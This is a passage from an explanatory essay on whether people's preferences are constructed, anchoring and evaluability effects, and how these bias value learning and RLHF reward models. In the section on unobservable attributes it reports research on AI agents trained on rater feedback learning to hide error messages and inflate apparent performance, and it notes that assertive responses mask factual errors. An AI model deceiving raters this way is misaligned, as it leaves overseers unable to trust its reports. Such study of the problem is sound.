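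Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as those with low numbers. Yet more than 95% of all the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and a similar share valued the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*. An irrelevant number influences the overall level of people's offers, but the differences between their offers for different items make sense.

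They explain it by supposing that people begin with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single one, so the first price they give is partly arbitrary and later prices follow from it. Suppose a student would consider paying anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If the student happens to agree to pay $25 for the average wine, they must then value the rare one at more than $25.

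The students may have known too little about the products, so Ariely and colleagues ran further experiments with an unpleasant noise. People heard the noise before saying how much they would want to be paid to hear it again. In one experiment with 132 people, some first considered hearing it again for 10 cents, some for 50 cents, and some saw no price. The groups then demanded an average of 40, 60 and 44 cents, respectively. All three groups demanded more for longer noises, and the gap between the 10-cent and 50-cent groups did not shrink over nine rounds.

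In an auction experiment that bears on Plott's hypothesis, 53 students bid in groups of six to eight to be paid for hearing the noise. Half of the groups had first considered 10 cents and the others $1. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group became more alike, but the 10-cent groups and the $1 groups did not move toward each other. For a 60-second noise, the average bid was 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the $1 groups. A researcher who saw only one group could have mistaken its growing agreement for students discovering what the noise was worth to them.

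Later evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) used the same procedure with common products and found only very weak effects, and none for lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

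*Anchoring and Cognitive Ability* (2010), by Bergman, Ellingsen and colleagues, did find an anchoring effect on product prices, which was weaker but still present among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. *Anchoring in Economics* (2021), a meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, found a moderate average effect. Irrelevant numbers therefore probably do influence prices, but the threefold differences in the original study are not a reliable measure of how much.

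It is also unclear whether the anchors changed people's preferences or only how people translated those preferences into money. In one of the noise experiments, 90 students also ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The anchor strongly affected the prices they demanded but had no detectable effect on the ranking. This would make sense if the students knew how unpleasant the noise was but not how many dollars that was worth.

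Another experiment makes this explanation less convincing, because it did not involve prices. People chose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and hearing the noise for various lengths of time. To avoid the drink, on average, those who had first considered one minute of noise would accept up to 82 seconds of it, and those who had first considered three minutes would accept up to 162 seconds. The second group accepted about twice as much noise even though both groups had tasted the drink and heard the noise.

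Even the direction of a preference can be uncertain. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later article by the same three researchers, reports an experiment in which students who first considered paying to hear their professor read poetry then offered money for it, while those who first considered being paid then demanded money. Both groups named larger amounts for longer readings.

### Preferences that exist before anyone asks

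In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson accepts that context influences people's answers, but thinks researchers have exaggerated how much of a preference it creates. He argues that much of the evidence that preferences are constructed reflects people's difficulty in evaluating absolute levels and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparisons are available. For example, a shopper who can't tell how firm a "medium" pillow is may choose it because it falls between "soft" and "firm". After a few nights, the shopper may be quite sure whether the pillow is comfortable.

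Simonson calls such preferences inherent, and thinks they can remain dormant until a person encounters the right product. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, summarizes his criticism that the evidence for construction often comes from methods chosen to make context effects as large as possible, even if this makes the experiments less realistic. If an experiment uses two equally attractive options and an attribute nobody understands, even a small influence can change the answer, so the result is little help in estimating how often context reverses a strong preference.

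Twin studies provide some of the most direct evidence for inherent preferences. In *On the Heritability of Consumer Decision Making* (2011), Simonson and Aner Sela found that identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did in their liking for products such as chocolate, mustard and jazz. Because identical twins share more of their genes, this suggests that some tastes have a lasting basis that doesn't depend on how a researcher asks about them. But the study was exploratory, and an inherited tendency to like jazz is far less specific than the price someone would pay for a concert ticket.

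In Simon (2008), people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, but returned to where they had started within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon concludes that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. However, the preferences had something stable to return to, as Simonson's view predicts. The result contrasts with coherent arbitrariness, in which the first answer constrains later ones. But the noise experiments on coherent arbitrariness lasted only about 25 minutes, so they can't show whether the anchors would have mattered a week later.

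Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and Payne replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argue that people can construct the same preference each time, so stability doesn't show that the preference existed beforehand. They also find the idea of an inherent preference unclear, and point out that context can affect how much people enjoy an experience as well as what they predict about it. If the label on a wine bottle changes how good the wine tastes, drinking the wine won't reveal a preference free of context.

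Part of this dispute is about what "constructed" means. *Values and preferences* argues that if it just means sensitive to context, then preferences are always constructed. It is more useful for a researcher measuring a preference to know how much the answer changes with context.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Whether a preference exists before the question is asked probably depends on the question. In *Value Elicitation* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of assumptions researchers make about what people have in mind before they answer. At one end, researchers assume people have *articulated values*, meaning they already have an opinion on nearly any topic and will report it if asked properly. At the other, they assume people have only *basic values*, such as caring about fairness or avoiding pain, and must work out what those imply for any question they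 haven't faced before. In between, they assume people have stable but incomplete views that help them answer an unfamiliar question.

People are most likely to have articulated values when a question is familiar, simple and about consequences they have experienced. Most coffee drinkers can say whether they want milk, and small changes in wording won't change their answer. People are more likely to have only basic values when a question is new, has uncertain consequences or brings parts of their lives into conflict. Few people have a ready answer to how much they would pay to save a species they have just heard of, or how candid an AI system should be with someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis.

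Fischhoff warned that researchers who assume articulated values may read too much into an answer that someone has just made up. He also warned that researchers who assume only basic values may read too little into an answer, and may confuse or influence a person who already knew what they wanted.

A person can also have an existing preference about one part of a question but not another. A user may know from long experience that they dislike long answers, but have no idea how many extra words they would accept for a 1% lower chance of an error.

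### Where evaluability fits

Evaluability predicts which answers will be unstable and in which direction, which the claim that people construct their preferences doesn't do by itself. People who see one option alone should give too little weight to the attributes they can't judge. Ariely and colleagues cite a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. The number of jobs was the harder attribute to judge, and people preferred the first candidate when they judged each alone and the second when they saw both.

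This kind of instability can occur even when people care deeply about the attribute, as Hsee and colleagues assume they do. Simonson's explanation of context effects also starts from people's difficulty in judging levels. In this respect, the evaluability hypothesis is compatible with inherent preferences, even though researchers often cite preference reversals as evidence that preferences are constructed.

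The compact disc player study provides some support for this reading, because students priced the players in the same order whether they saw both or knew the usual range of distortion. This match would be less likely if people decided from scratch each time how much distortion mattered. But both kinds of information could have made distortion seem important, which would also fit the view that people construct preferences when asked. A better test would include people who don't care about the attribute, like the traveler whose employer pays for the hotel room. If the information makes an attribute seem important, it should change their answers too.

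Evaluability doesn't explain all the instability in people's answers. The students who heard the noise knew how unpleasant it was, yet an irrelevant number affected their prices. Ariely and colleagues also describe a 1998 study by Frederick and Fischhoff, in which people priced different quantities of ordinary groceries. Quantity affected prices 2.5 times as much when the same person priced both amounts as when different people priced each one. This was true even of toilet paper, although most shoppers can easily judge a number of rolls. The poetry reading raises a different problem, because the evaluability hypothesis assumes that people know whether more of something is better or worse, and people who don't know whether they would enjoy it can't tell.

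### What there is for a system to learn

The three positions disagree about whether a value-learning system has a fixed target. A simple model shows how:

answer = underlying preference + effect of the procedure + random error

If people have inherent preferences, those preferences are the target for a system that learns values from reports, and they stay the same however the researcher asks. Collecting more answers in the same way reduces random error, but not the effect of the procedure. The system therefore needs answers from several procedures, or some independent knowledge of how each one influences people.

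If people discover their preferences, the target is also fixed, but the system can observe it only as experience reduces the other two terms. Answers from people who have used a product for months should then count more than first impressions. When people make a decision only once, the system may never observe the answers it needs.

If people construct their preferences, the first term may not exist for some questions. Two careful procedures could then produce different answers without either being a mistake, and no amount of data would show which one was right. The social security experiment suggests that a system could still learn part of what it needs. Nearly every student preferred the keyboard to the trackball, which makes that order a reasonable target. But the average difference in what they would pay for the two was about $7 among students with the lowest numbers and $29 among those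 with the highest. A system that has to weigh a better keyboard against something else would need the size of that difference, which these answers can't provide.

Some researchers who think people construct their preferences when asked also think surveys should have a different goal. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), compare survey designers to architects who build a defensible expression of value, rather than archaeologists who uncover an existing one. They recommend breaking a complicated question into parts, helping people think about each one, and combining the results by a method that others can inspect. The quality of the answer then depends on how well these steps are done.

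If people form a preference only when asked about it, the person who designs the question has a great deal of influence over their answer. Slovic describes this problem in medicine, where doctors are supposed to inform patients and then let them decide. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that if a patient forms a preference during that conversation, the doctor is helping to create the preference they are supposed to respect. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for it. An AI developer who writes questions for annotators has similar influence over their answers, usually without a conversation in which the annotators could object.

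## What a learning system infers from reports on hard-to-evaluate attributes

A system that learns from people's ratings can get their preferences wrong, even definite ones, when they can't judge every attribute of what they are rating. A small hypothetical model, not taken from any of the studies, shows how.

Suppose a shopping assistant learns what customers want from their ratings of air purifiers. Each customer sees one purifier and learns how quiet it is and how many cubic meters of air it cleans in an hour. Most people can tell whether a machine is quiet, but few know whether 300 cubic meters an hour is good. The model for each rating is:

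report = (w₁ × s₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × s₂ × x₂) + noise

Each attribute has a level, x, and a *true weight*, w, which is how much one more unit of it is worth to the customer. The customer's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of this value that affects the rating, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Sensitivity corresponds to k in the algebra of preference reversals, except that each attribute has its own. A product with more attributes would have more terms.

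Now suppose the assistant assumes that customers can judge everything perfectly. It looks at how ratings change with the cleaning rate. When x₁ goes up by one unit, the average rating goes up by w₁ × s₁, so the assistant learns that product as the weight:

| | Cleaning rate | Quietness |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 100 | 60 |
| Sensitivity when customers see one purifier | 0.2 | 1 |
| Learned weight | 20 | 60 |

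If the assistant must choose between one more unit of cleaning and one more unit of quietness, it picks quietness, because it estimates quietness at 60 and cleaning at 20. The customer gets a unit worth 60 instead of one worth 100.

Equally low sensitivities would keep the weights in the right order, as with Hsee's televisions. If both were 0.5, the learned weights would be 50 for cleaning and 30 for quietness. But if sensitivity to quietness is 1, the assistant ranks the two improvements wrongly whenever sensitivity to the cleaning rate is below 0.6. At 0.7 it ranks them correctly, but it would still give up a unit of cleaning, worth 100, for 1.2 units of quietness, worth 72.

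Economists use a similar model for people who pay too little attention to something. Gabaix, in *Behavioral inattention*, describes a person who perceives a mixture of an attribute's true level and a default level, usually the average. The true level's share of the mixture is m, a number from 0 to 1. The default adds the same amount to every rating, so it doesn't affect the weights a system learns.

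Gabaix also shows why a low m can be reasonable. If a person has only an unreliable impression of a level, their best guess should stay close to the average. The share they should give to their impression is:

m = variance of true levels / (variance of true levels + variance of errors)

If the errors have four times the variance of the true levels, m is 0.2. A customer with only a vague idea of what cleaning rates mean is therefore right to give them little weight in the rating. The assistant is wrong to assume that sensitivity is 1.

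The average estimate of m in the studies Gabaix collected is 0.44. Many of them concern parts of a price that are easy to overlook, such as taxes, so the figure is a poor guide to how people rate AI responses. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found a similar pattern more widely, in more than 30 experiments where people's decisions generally responded too little to the economic facts that should have determined them.

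### Why more reports don't help

More reports reduce the *noise*, or random error, in a learned weight but not its *bias*, which here is the gap between 20 and the true weight of 100.

Suppose the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 100. The assistant estimates each weight by comparing the average rating at a higher level with the average rating one unit lower, using separate ratings for the two attributes. This is what it would typically conclude:

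| Ratings at each level | 95% range for the weight of cleaning | Chance of ranking cleaning above quietness |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −78 to 118 | 29% |
| 200 | 0 to 40 | 0.2% |
| 20,000 | 18 to 22 | almost zero |

With only eight ratings at each level, the assistant can't rule out the true weight of 100, and it sometimes ranks the attributes correctly by luck. With 20,000, it confidently infers an incorrect weight of 20. Testing it on new ratings would not expose the error, because a weight of 20 predicts those ratings better than the true weight would.

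Training on comparisons has the same limitation. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, asked what standard Bradley-Terry training recovers without assuming that true scores exist. With enough data, it recovers how often people report preferring each response to another, if one reward per response can reproduce those frequencies. Otherwise it finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If raters can't judge an attribute, the recovered frequencies will reflect that.

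### Caring little or judging poorly

The assistant could correct the learned weight if it were given a sensitivity to the cleaning rate of 0.2. But it can infer only the product of weight and sensitivity from the ratings. A product of 20 could come from a weight of 100 and a sensitivity of 0.2, or from a weight of 20 and a sensitivity of 1. As with the two hotel travelers, the assistant can't tell from the ratings whether customers don't care much about the cleaning rate or can't interpret the number.

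Economists call this an *identification problem*, because different explanations predict the same data. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces a version of it to Block and Marschak, who wrote in 1960 about a man who sometimes chooses one object and sometimes another. He may have trouble perceiving how the objects differ, or he may know exactly how they differ and like them almost equally. Caplin argues that records of final choices can't distinguish these cases, and that economists need richer data, such as what people believed when they chose.

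One way to get richer data is to ask in a second way. The assistant could show customers two purifiers side by side, or tell them the usual range of cleaning rates, as Hsee did with distortion in compact disc players. Here are three possible results:

| Explanation | True weight | Sensitivity | Effect of one unit, original question | Effect of one unit, new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers care little about cleaning | 20 | 1 both times | 20 | 20 |
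| Customers care but struggled to judge it | 100 | 0.2, then 0.8 | 20 | 80 |
| The new question makes cleaning seem more important | 20, then 80 | 1 both times | 20 | 80 |

A rise from 20 to 80 means that customers can't have both cared little throughout and already been able to judge the cleaning rate. If the true weight stayed the same and sensitivity can't exceed 1, the true weight must be at least 80. It could be higher, since customers may still not fully understand the cleaning rate.

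But the new question would also produce a rise if it changed the weight, perhaps because customers took the extra information as a hint or formed their preference while answering. The data are the same in the last two rows, so the second question separates how much customers care from how well they judge only if the true weight stays fixed. A side-by-side comparison might also make people overreact to a difference, which would mean a sensitivity above 1. Even the minimum of 80 would then be wrong.

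An effect that stays at 20 is ambiguous too. The customers may not care, or the new information may not have helped them.

Some economic models let a researcher separate attention from preference. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves that this is possible for two rules of choice if the researcher can observe what people choose when different sets of attributes are in view. Online stores that let shoppers filter products by attribute may already have suitable data. The method recovers how people rank the options on each attribute, but the assistant needs more than that to weigh cleaning against quietness. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that price changes can reveal what is good for a consumer under another model of limited attention, but notes that several models of imperfect choice are indistinguishable from rational choice.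 These results depend on the researcher having the right model of attention.

### Any behavior is compatible with any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of the identification problem. They describe a person as a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function assigns each action in each situation its value to the person. The planner, which includes all of the person's reasoning and biases, turns a reward function into behavior. In the purifier model, the true weights correspond to the reward function and the sensitivities belong to the planner.

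Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behavior is enough to prove this. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if the system knows what the person would do in every situation.

This ignorance can lead a system to choose badly. A system's *regret* is the value it loses compared with the best it could have done. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible, and the system can't rule out that reward function without further assumptions.

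A natural reply is that the system should prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
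- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any sensible explanation has an opposite of similar complexity, in which the person's values and the way they pursue them are both reversed. In the purifier model, a weight of −100 and a sensitivity of −0.2 also give a product of 20, which would describe customers who hate clean air but misjudge which purifiers provide it. The model rules out this case only because it requires sensitivity to be between 0 and 1. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of requirement a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what people want or how they reason that observation alone can't establish.

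The argument about simplicity is less secure than the first theorem. It depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, partly because it has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay for wine.

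Learning values may still be possible despite the theorem, since people judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough for a machine. Interpreting the compact disc experiment requires the modest assumption that learning the usual range of distortion doesn't change how much a student wants a player with less distortion. The prices alone can't establish this.

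### What optimization does to neglected attributes

A system that underweights an attribute will trade it away too easily. The harm depends on how strongly the system optimizes and what it can trade away.

Developers usually limit how far RLHF can move a model from its original behavior. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the standard formula for the result:

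new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and λ sets the strength of the penalty for changing the model. A smaller λ allows stronger optimization. Suppose the assistant at first recommends an extra unit of cleaning half the time and an extra unit of quietness the other half. With the learned weights of 20 and 60 as rewards, training has this effect:

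| | Chance of recommending cleaning | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80 |
| λ = 40 | 27% | 71 |
| λ = 10 | 2% | 61 |

The assistant gets worse as it optimizes more strongly for the learned reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* also constructs a case in which the reward looks accurate on the training data, but training the assistant on that reward produces fewer responses that people would truly accept.

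Now suppose a system designs purifiers instead of recommending them. If it has one unit to divide between quietness and cleaning, and can trade them one for one, it puts the whole unit into quietness, just as it would if cleaning had no weight.

The result is less extreme if each extra bit of an attribute costs more than the last. Suppose the system can choose any levels for which x₁² + x₂² = 1. These are the designs it would choose with different weights:

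| Weights the system uses | Cleaning | Quietness | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights (100 and 60) | 0.86 | 0.51 | 117 |
| Learned weights (20 and 60) | 0.32 | 0.95 | 89 |
| No weight on cleaning (0 and 60) | 0 | 1 | 60 |

Even a weight that is far too low can preserve some of an attribute. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when some attributes get no weight at all. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level. A robot receives a *proxy*, an objective that includes only some of the attributes and increases with each one it includes. The robot keeps improving the proxy indefinitely, and nobody changes it.

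Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

This may be acceptable if the minimum is tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of achievable states that give the person at least that much be *compact*. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimizing the proxy will eventually lower the person's utility to any given level. If the condition doesn't hold, the theorem no longer guarantees this result for every proxy.

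Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Total utility rises at first, then falls below where it started. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of these attributes.

The theorem's conditions may not hold in practice, because many attributes can't fall without limit. Suppose the four attributes on the website can't go below zero and their squares must add up to 100. If the site starts with only diversity and well-being, at 7.1 each, total utility is about 14. It reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5, and returns to about 14 when only revenue and engagement are left. Optimizing past the peak undoes the gain, but it doesn't leave total utility lower than at the start.

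Attributes don't always compete. A better fan could make an air purifier both quieter and more effective. Developers also limit how much training changes a model, stop training, and revise their objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their robot can be useful if it leaves the attributes omitted from the proxy unchanged, or if the person regularly updates the proxy and the robot works slowly and without waste.

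The second remedy, updating the proxy, is less reliable when attributes are hard to evaluate, because a person has to notice which attributes now matter most. Customers who can't tell a good cleaning rate from a bad one may not notice that purifiers have been getting worse.

The theorem also applies only to attributes the objective leaves out entirely. A hard-to-evaluate attribute usually keeps some weight, so the theorem describes the extreme case in which sensitivity is zero.

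### What comparisons can and can't add

Seeing purifiers rated at 300 and 400 cubic meters an hour side by side should make a customer more sensitive to the rating, but it doesn't show whether the extra 100 would make any difference in a small bedroom. A customer who doesn't know this and can't work it out is still guessing how much the extra capacity matters.

Developers can lose more information when they convert comparisons into rewards, because almost everyone can agree on which option is better even when the difference is trivial. Suppose 95% of customers choose the purifier with the higher cleaning rate when the two are otherwise identical, and 95% choose the quieter one when only the noise differs. The Bradley-Terry formula then assigns both improvements a reward of about 2.9, the logarithm of 95/5, even though one is worth 100 to customers and the other 60.

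*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this point with two AI responses, one that corrects an obvious spelling mistake and one that corrects dangerous medical advice. If nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, the formula treats the corrections as equally important. The paper proves that no training method based only on which response won each comparison can always find the model a developer would most prefer. The comparisons show which response is better for each request, but not whether a large improvement on one request outweighs small losses on two others.

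One proposal is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one. Five raters answered this question for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. A model trained on their prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. Some advantage was likely, since the first model had trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict. Prices don't remove the evaluability problem, because a rater who doesn't realize that a piece of medical advice is dangerous won't pay much to correct it.

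*ResponseRank* (2025) is more favorable to comparisons, arguing that standard training often captures some of the strength of people's preferences and that RLHF would otherwise struggle to work as well as it does. This can happen if people make more mistakes when the difference between two responses matters less, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Comparisons are also more informative when each option has a different advantage. If customers choose between a purifier with one more unit of cleaning and one with one more unit of quietness, their choices depend on how much they value each. If seeing both purifiers raises sensitivity to cleaning from 0.2 to 0.8, cleaning counts for 80 and quietness for 60, so most customers will choose the purifier that cleans better, which is the better one for them. A researcher could then vary the amount of extra quietness until customers split evenly. This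 would still put the value of cleaning at 80 rather than 100, but it would correctly rank cleaning above quietness.

### Attributes that raters can't observe

Comparing two options side by side doesn't help if the rater can't see the important difference between them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an AI agent that installs software while a human rater sees only a log of what happened. The agent can hide any error messages from the log. If the rater rarely suspects the agent of doing this, training on the rater's comparisons will favor hiding errors.

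The hidden attribute can still get a nonzero weight, because raters guess at what they can't see. Lang and colleagues assume that raters compare how good they *expect* the outcomes to be, given what they observed. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then learns to produce whatever looks best to raters. They prove that if this differs from what is best, the trained agent must make raters overestimate its work more than the best agent would (*deceptive inflation*), sacrifice real value to stop them from underestimating it (*overjustification*), or both. An agent overjustifies, for example, if it fills the log with details the rater doesn't want just to prove that the installation worked. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

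Knowing what raters believe helps a system infer their values, but it isn't always enough. Suppose two outcomes produce identical logs, and a rater thinks they are equally likely. If the first outcome is worth 10 to the rater and the second is worth 2, the rater values the log at 6, and would do the same if the values were swapped. A system that knows the rater's beliefs exactly still can't tell which outcome to aim for, however many comparisons it collects.

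In other cases, comparisons of logs provide enough information to work out the value of every outcome, and small mistakes about the raters' beliefs then cause only small errors in the result. Lang and colleagues tested four simple cases with simulated raters. Standard training failed in all four, while accounting for the raters' beliefs led to the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons had not fully determined what the rater wanted.

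Raters' preferences also depend on their beliefs about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can drive along a cliff or take a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better only if the car drives well, so a rater's choice depends on how capable they think it is. In a study, Dandekar and colleagues changed human raters' preferences by changing their beliefs about the system's abilities. A learner that ignored these beliefs could mistake a rater's confidence in the car for indifference to safety.

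The learner can also have incomplete information. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a system that has to guess hidden facts, such as a user's goals, using an imperfect model of how those facts change. They derive an upper limit on the error in the learned reward. One part of this limit shrinks as the system collects more comparisons, but another part depends on how wrong the model is, and more comparisons do not remove it.

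Raters can also misjudge something they can see in full. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a rater who has every line of a mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. In their theory, the value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person cares about it. The person's feedback is the same sum, but with the features as the person *believes* them to be. The purifier model is a simple case in which a customer perceives only a fifth of any difference in cleaning rate.

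Lang and Forré prove that a system can recover the true values if it knows how people form these beliefs and the believed features vary in enough ways to reconstruct the real ones. In the purifier model, these conditions hold if the system knows the sensitivities and none of them is zero. The system could then divide the learned weight of 20 by 0.2 to get the true weight of 100. If customers never saw the cleaning rate and had no way to guess it, the learned weight would be zero whether or not they cared about clean air.

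## Evidence from human ratings of AI responses

No published study appears to have directly tested evaluability in AI feedback. Such a test would resemble Hsee's experiment with compact disc players. Researchers would show people the same AI responses alone or side by side, tell only some of them what a typical response is like, and check whether a hard-to-judge attribute such as accuracy affected their ratings more. The existing evidence is either *consistent*, meaning that evaluability predicts the results but other explanations do too, or an *analogy* from other tasks or from AI models acting as judges.

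Two recent studies have part of the right design. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares single and joint evaluation, but the raters are language models, and they rate feelings about outcomes rather than answers to a user. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026) had ten people rate AI-generated charts one at a time for readability, precision and looks, then choose between the same charts side by side. The paper analyzes only the choices and leaves the ratings for later work.

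### Translators who saw one translation or two

The closest thing to a direct test comes from machine translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked the errors in translated news and labeled each one by type and severity. They saw a single translation in one condition and two translations of the same passage in the other. The same three translators judged each translation in both conditions.

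The translators marked more major accuracy errors (those that significantly change the meaning) when they saw two Chinese-to-English translations side by side than when they saw one alone. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages from one system and found many accuracy errors that the translators had not marked when they saw that translation alone. The translators also reclassified some terminology or style errors as accuracy errors when they saw the translations side by side. There was no similar increase for English-to-German translations.

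The Chinese result is consistent with evaluability, because accuracy counted for more when the translators could compare. However, the second translation may simply have helped them notice errors. If prices rise in one version and fall in the other, a translator will check the Chinese. Evaluability concerns information that people have but find hard to judge, whereas an unnoticed error is missing information, like the hotel price hidden until checkout. The reclassified errors fit evaluability better, because the translators had noticed them both times.

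Another weakness is that Song and colleagues used single-translation judgments from 2023 but collected the side-by-side ones in 2024, so the translators' habits may have changed in between.

Comparison also made the translators more consistent. When two translations of a Chinese passage contained the same error, the translators marked it in both 27% of the time if they had judged each translation alone. The rate was 68% for translations they saw together, and 47% for translations they judged in the side-by-side condition but never saw as a pair. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations may have refined the translators' general standards, which would fit Hsee's view that people carry information from one judgment to the next.

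Song and colleagues compared five pairs of Chinese-to-English translation systems. In each pair, translators rated the same system higher whether they saw one translation at a time or two. The systems in each pair were close in quality, so the rankings could have reversed fairly easily.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Researchers have more often studied whether ratings and comparisons of the same AI responses agree. In an early study, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses and, separately, choices between pairs of them. They then checked whether the response with the higher rating was also the one people chose. These are the results for 500 pairs judged by people:

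| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agreed | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings differed, but the comparison was a tie | 17.5% |
| Ratings and comparison had opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two formats gave different results about 60% of the time, but most of these differences involved a tie in one format, which is not a preference reversal. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, the preference reversed about a third of the time.

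Ordinary inconsistency could explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues found that even when the format stayed the same, one annotator's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie called by just one side as half a match.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared ratings and choices made by the same people. In the study, 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of responses from a dataset published by Anthropic. Each student rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between them. A student's ratings and choices matched exactly for 60% of pairs and favored different responses for 12%. The 60% match is close to the agreement between two students who judged the same pair in the same format, which was 54% with ratings and 59% with choices.

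Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. That may be right, but neither they nor Bansal and colleagues report having people answer twice in the same format. Without that baseline, it is hard to say how much of the disagreement came from the change in format.

Evaluability also predicts that accuracy should matter more when people compare responses, and that easily seen qualities should matter relatively more when they rate one response alone. The examples in *Peering Through Preferences* are mixed. In one, people rated a denser response higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In another, people chose the denser response when comparing, but those who rated it alone penalized it for its density. The disagreement between formats is therefore only weak evidence for evaluability, but good evidence that the two formats are not interchangeable.

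The choice of format also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by the model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses to each request. People judged the picks against another model's responses, and Bansal and colleagues measured how much each reward model improved the win rate over unselected responses:

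| How people judged the picks | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing responses | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating single responses | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Training on comparisons looked about twice as good when people compared responses, but had no advantage when people rated them (the 0.7-point difference in the second row is too small to count as a reversal). A developer who tested only with comparisons would have concluded that comparisons are clearly the better training data.

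It is also unclear whether comparisons produce more reliable answers. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) collected 47,320 human comparisons of responses based on retrieved documents and found them reliable for their cost. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear evidence that students agreed with each other more when they made comparisons. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 people with graduate-level education were often inconsistent when they compared responses, particularly on a harder set of questions. They sometimes preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

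### Confidence in place of accuracy

If people can't judge how accurate a response is, they may rely on something easier to judge, such as how confident it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by having language models write more and less assertive responses. They found that annotators tended to miss factual errors in assertive responses. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

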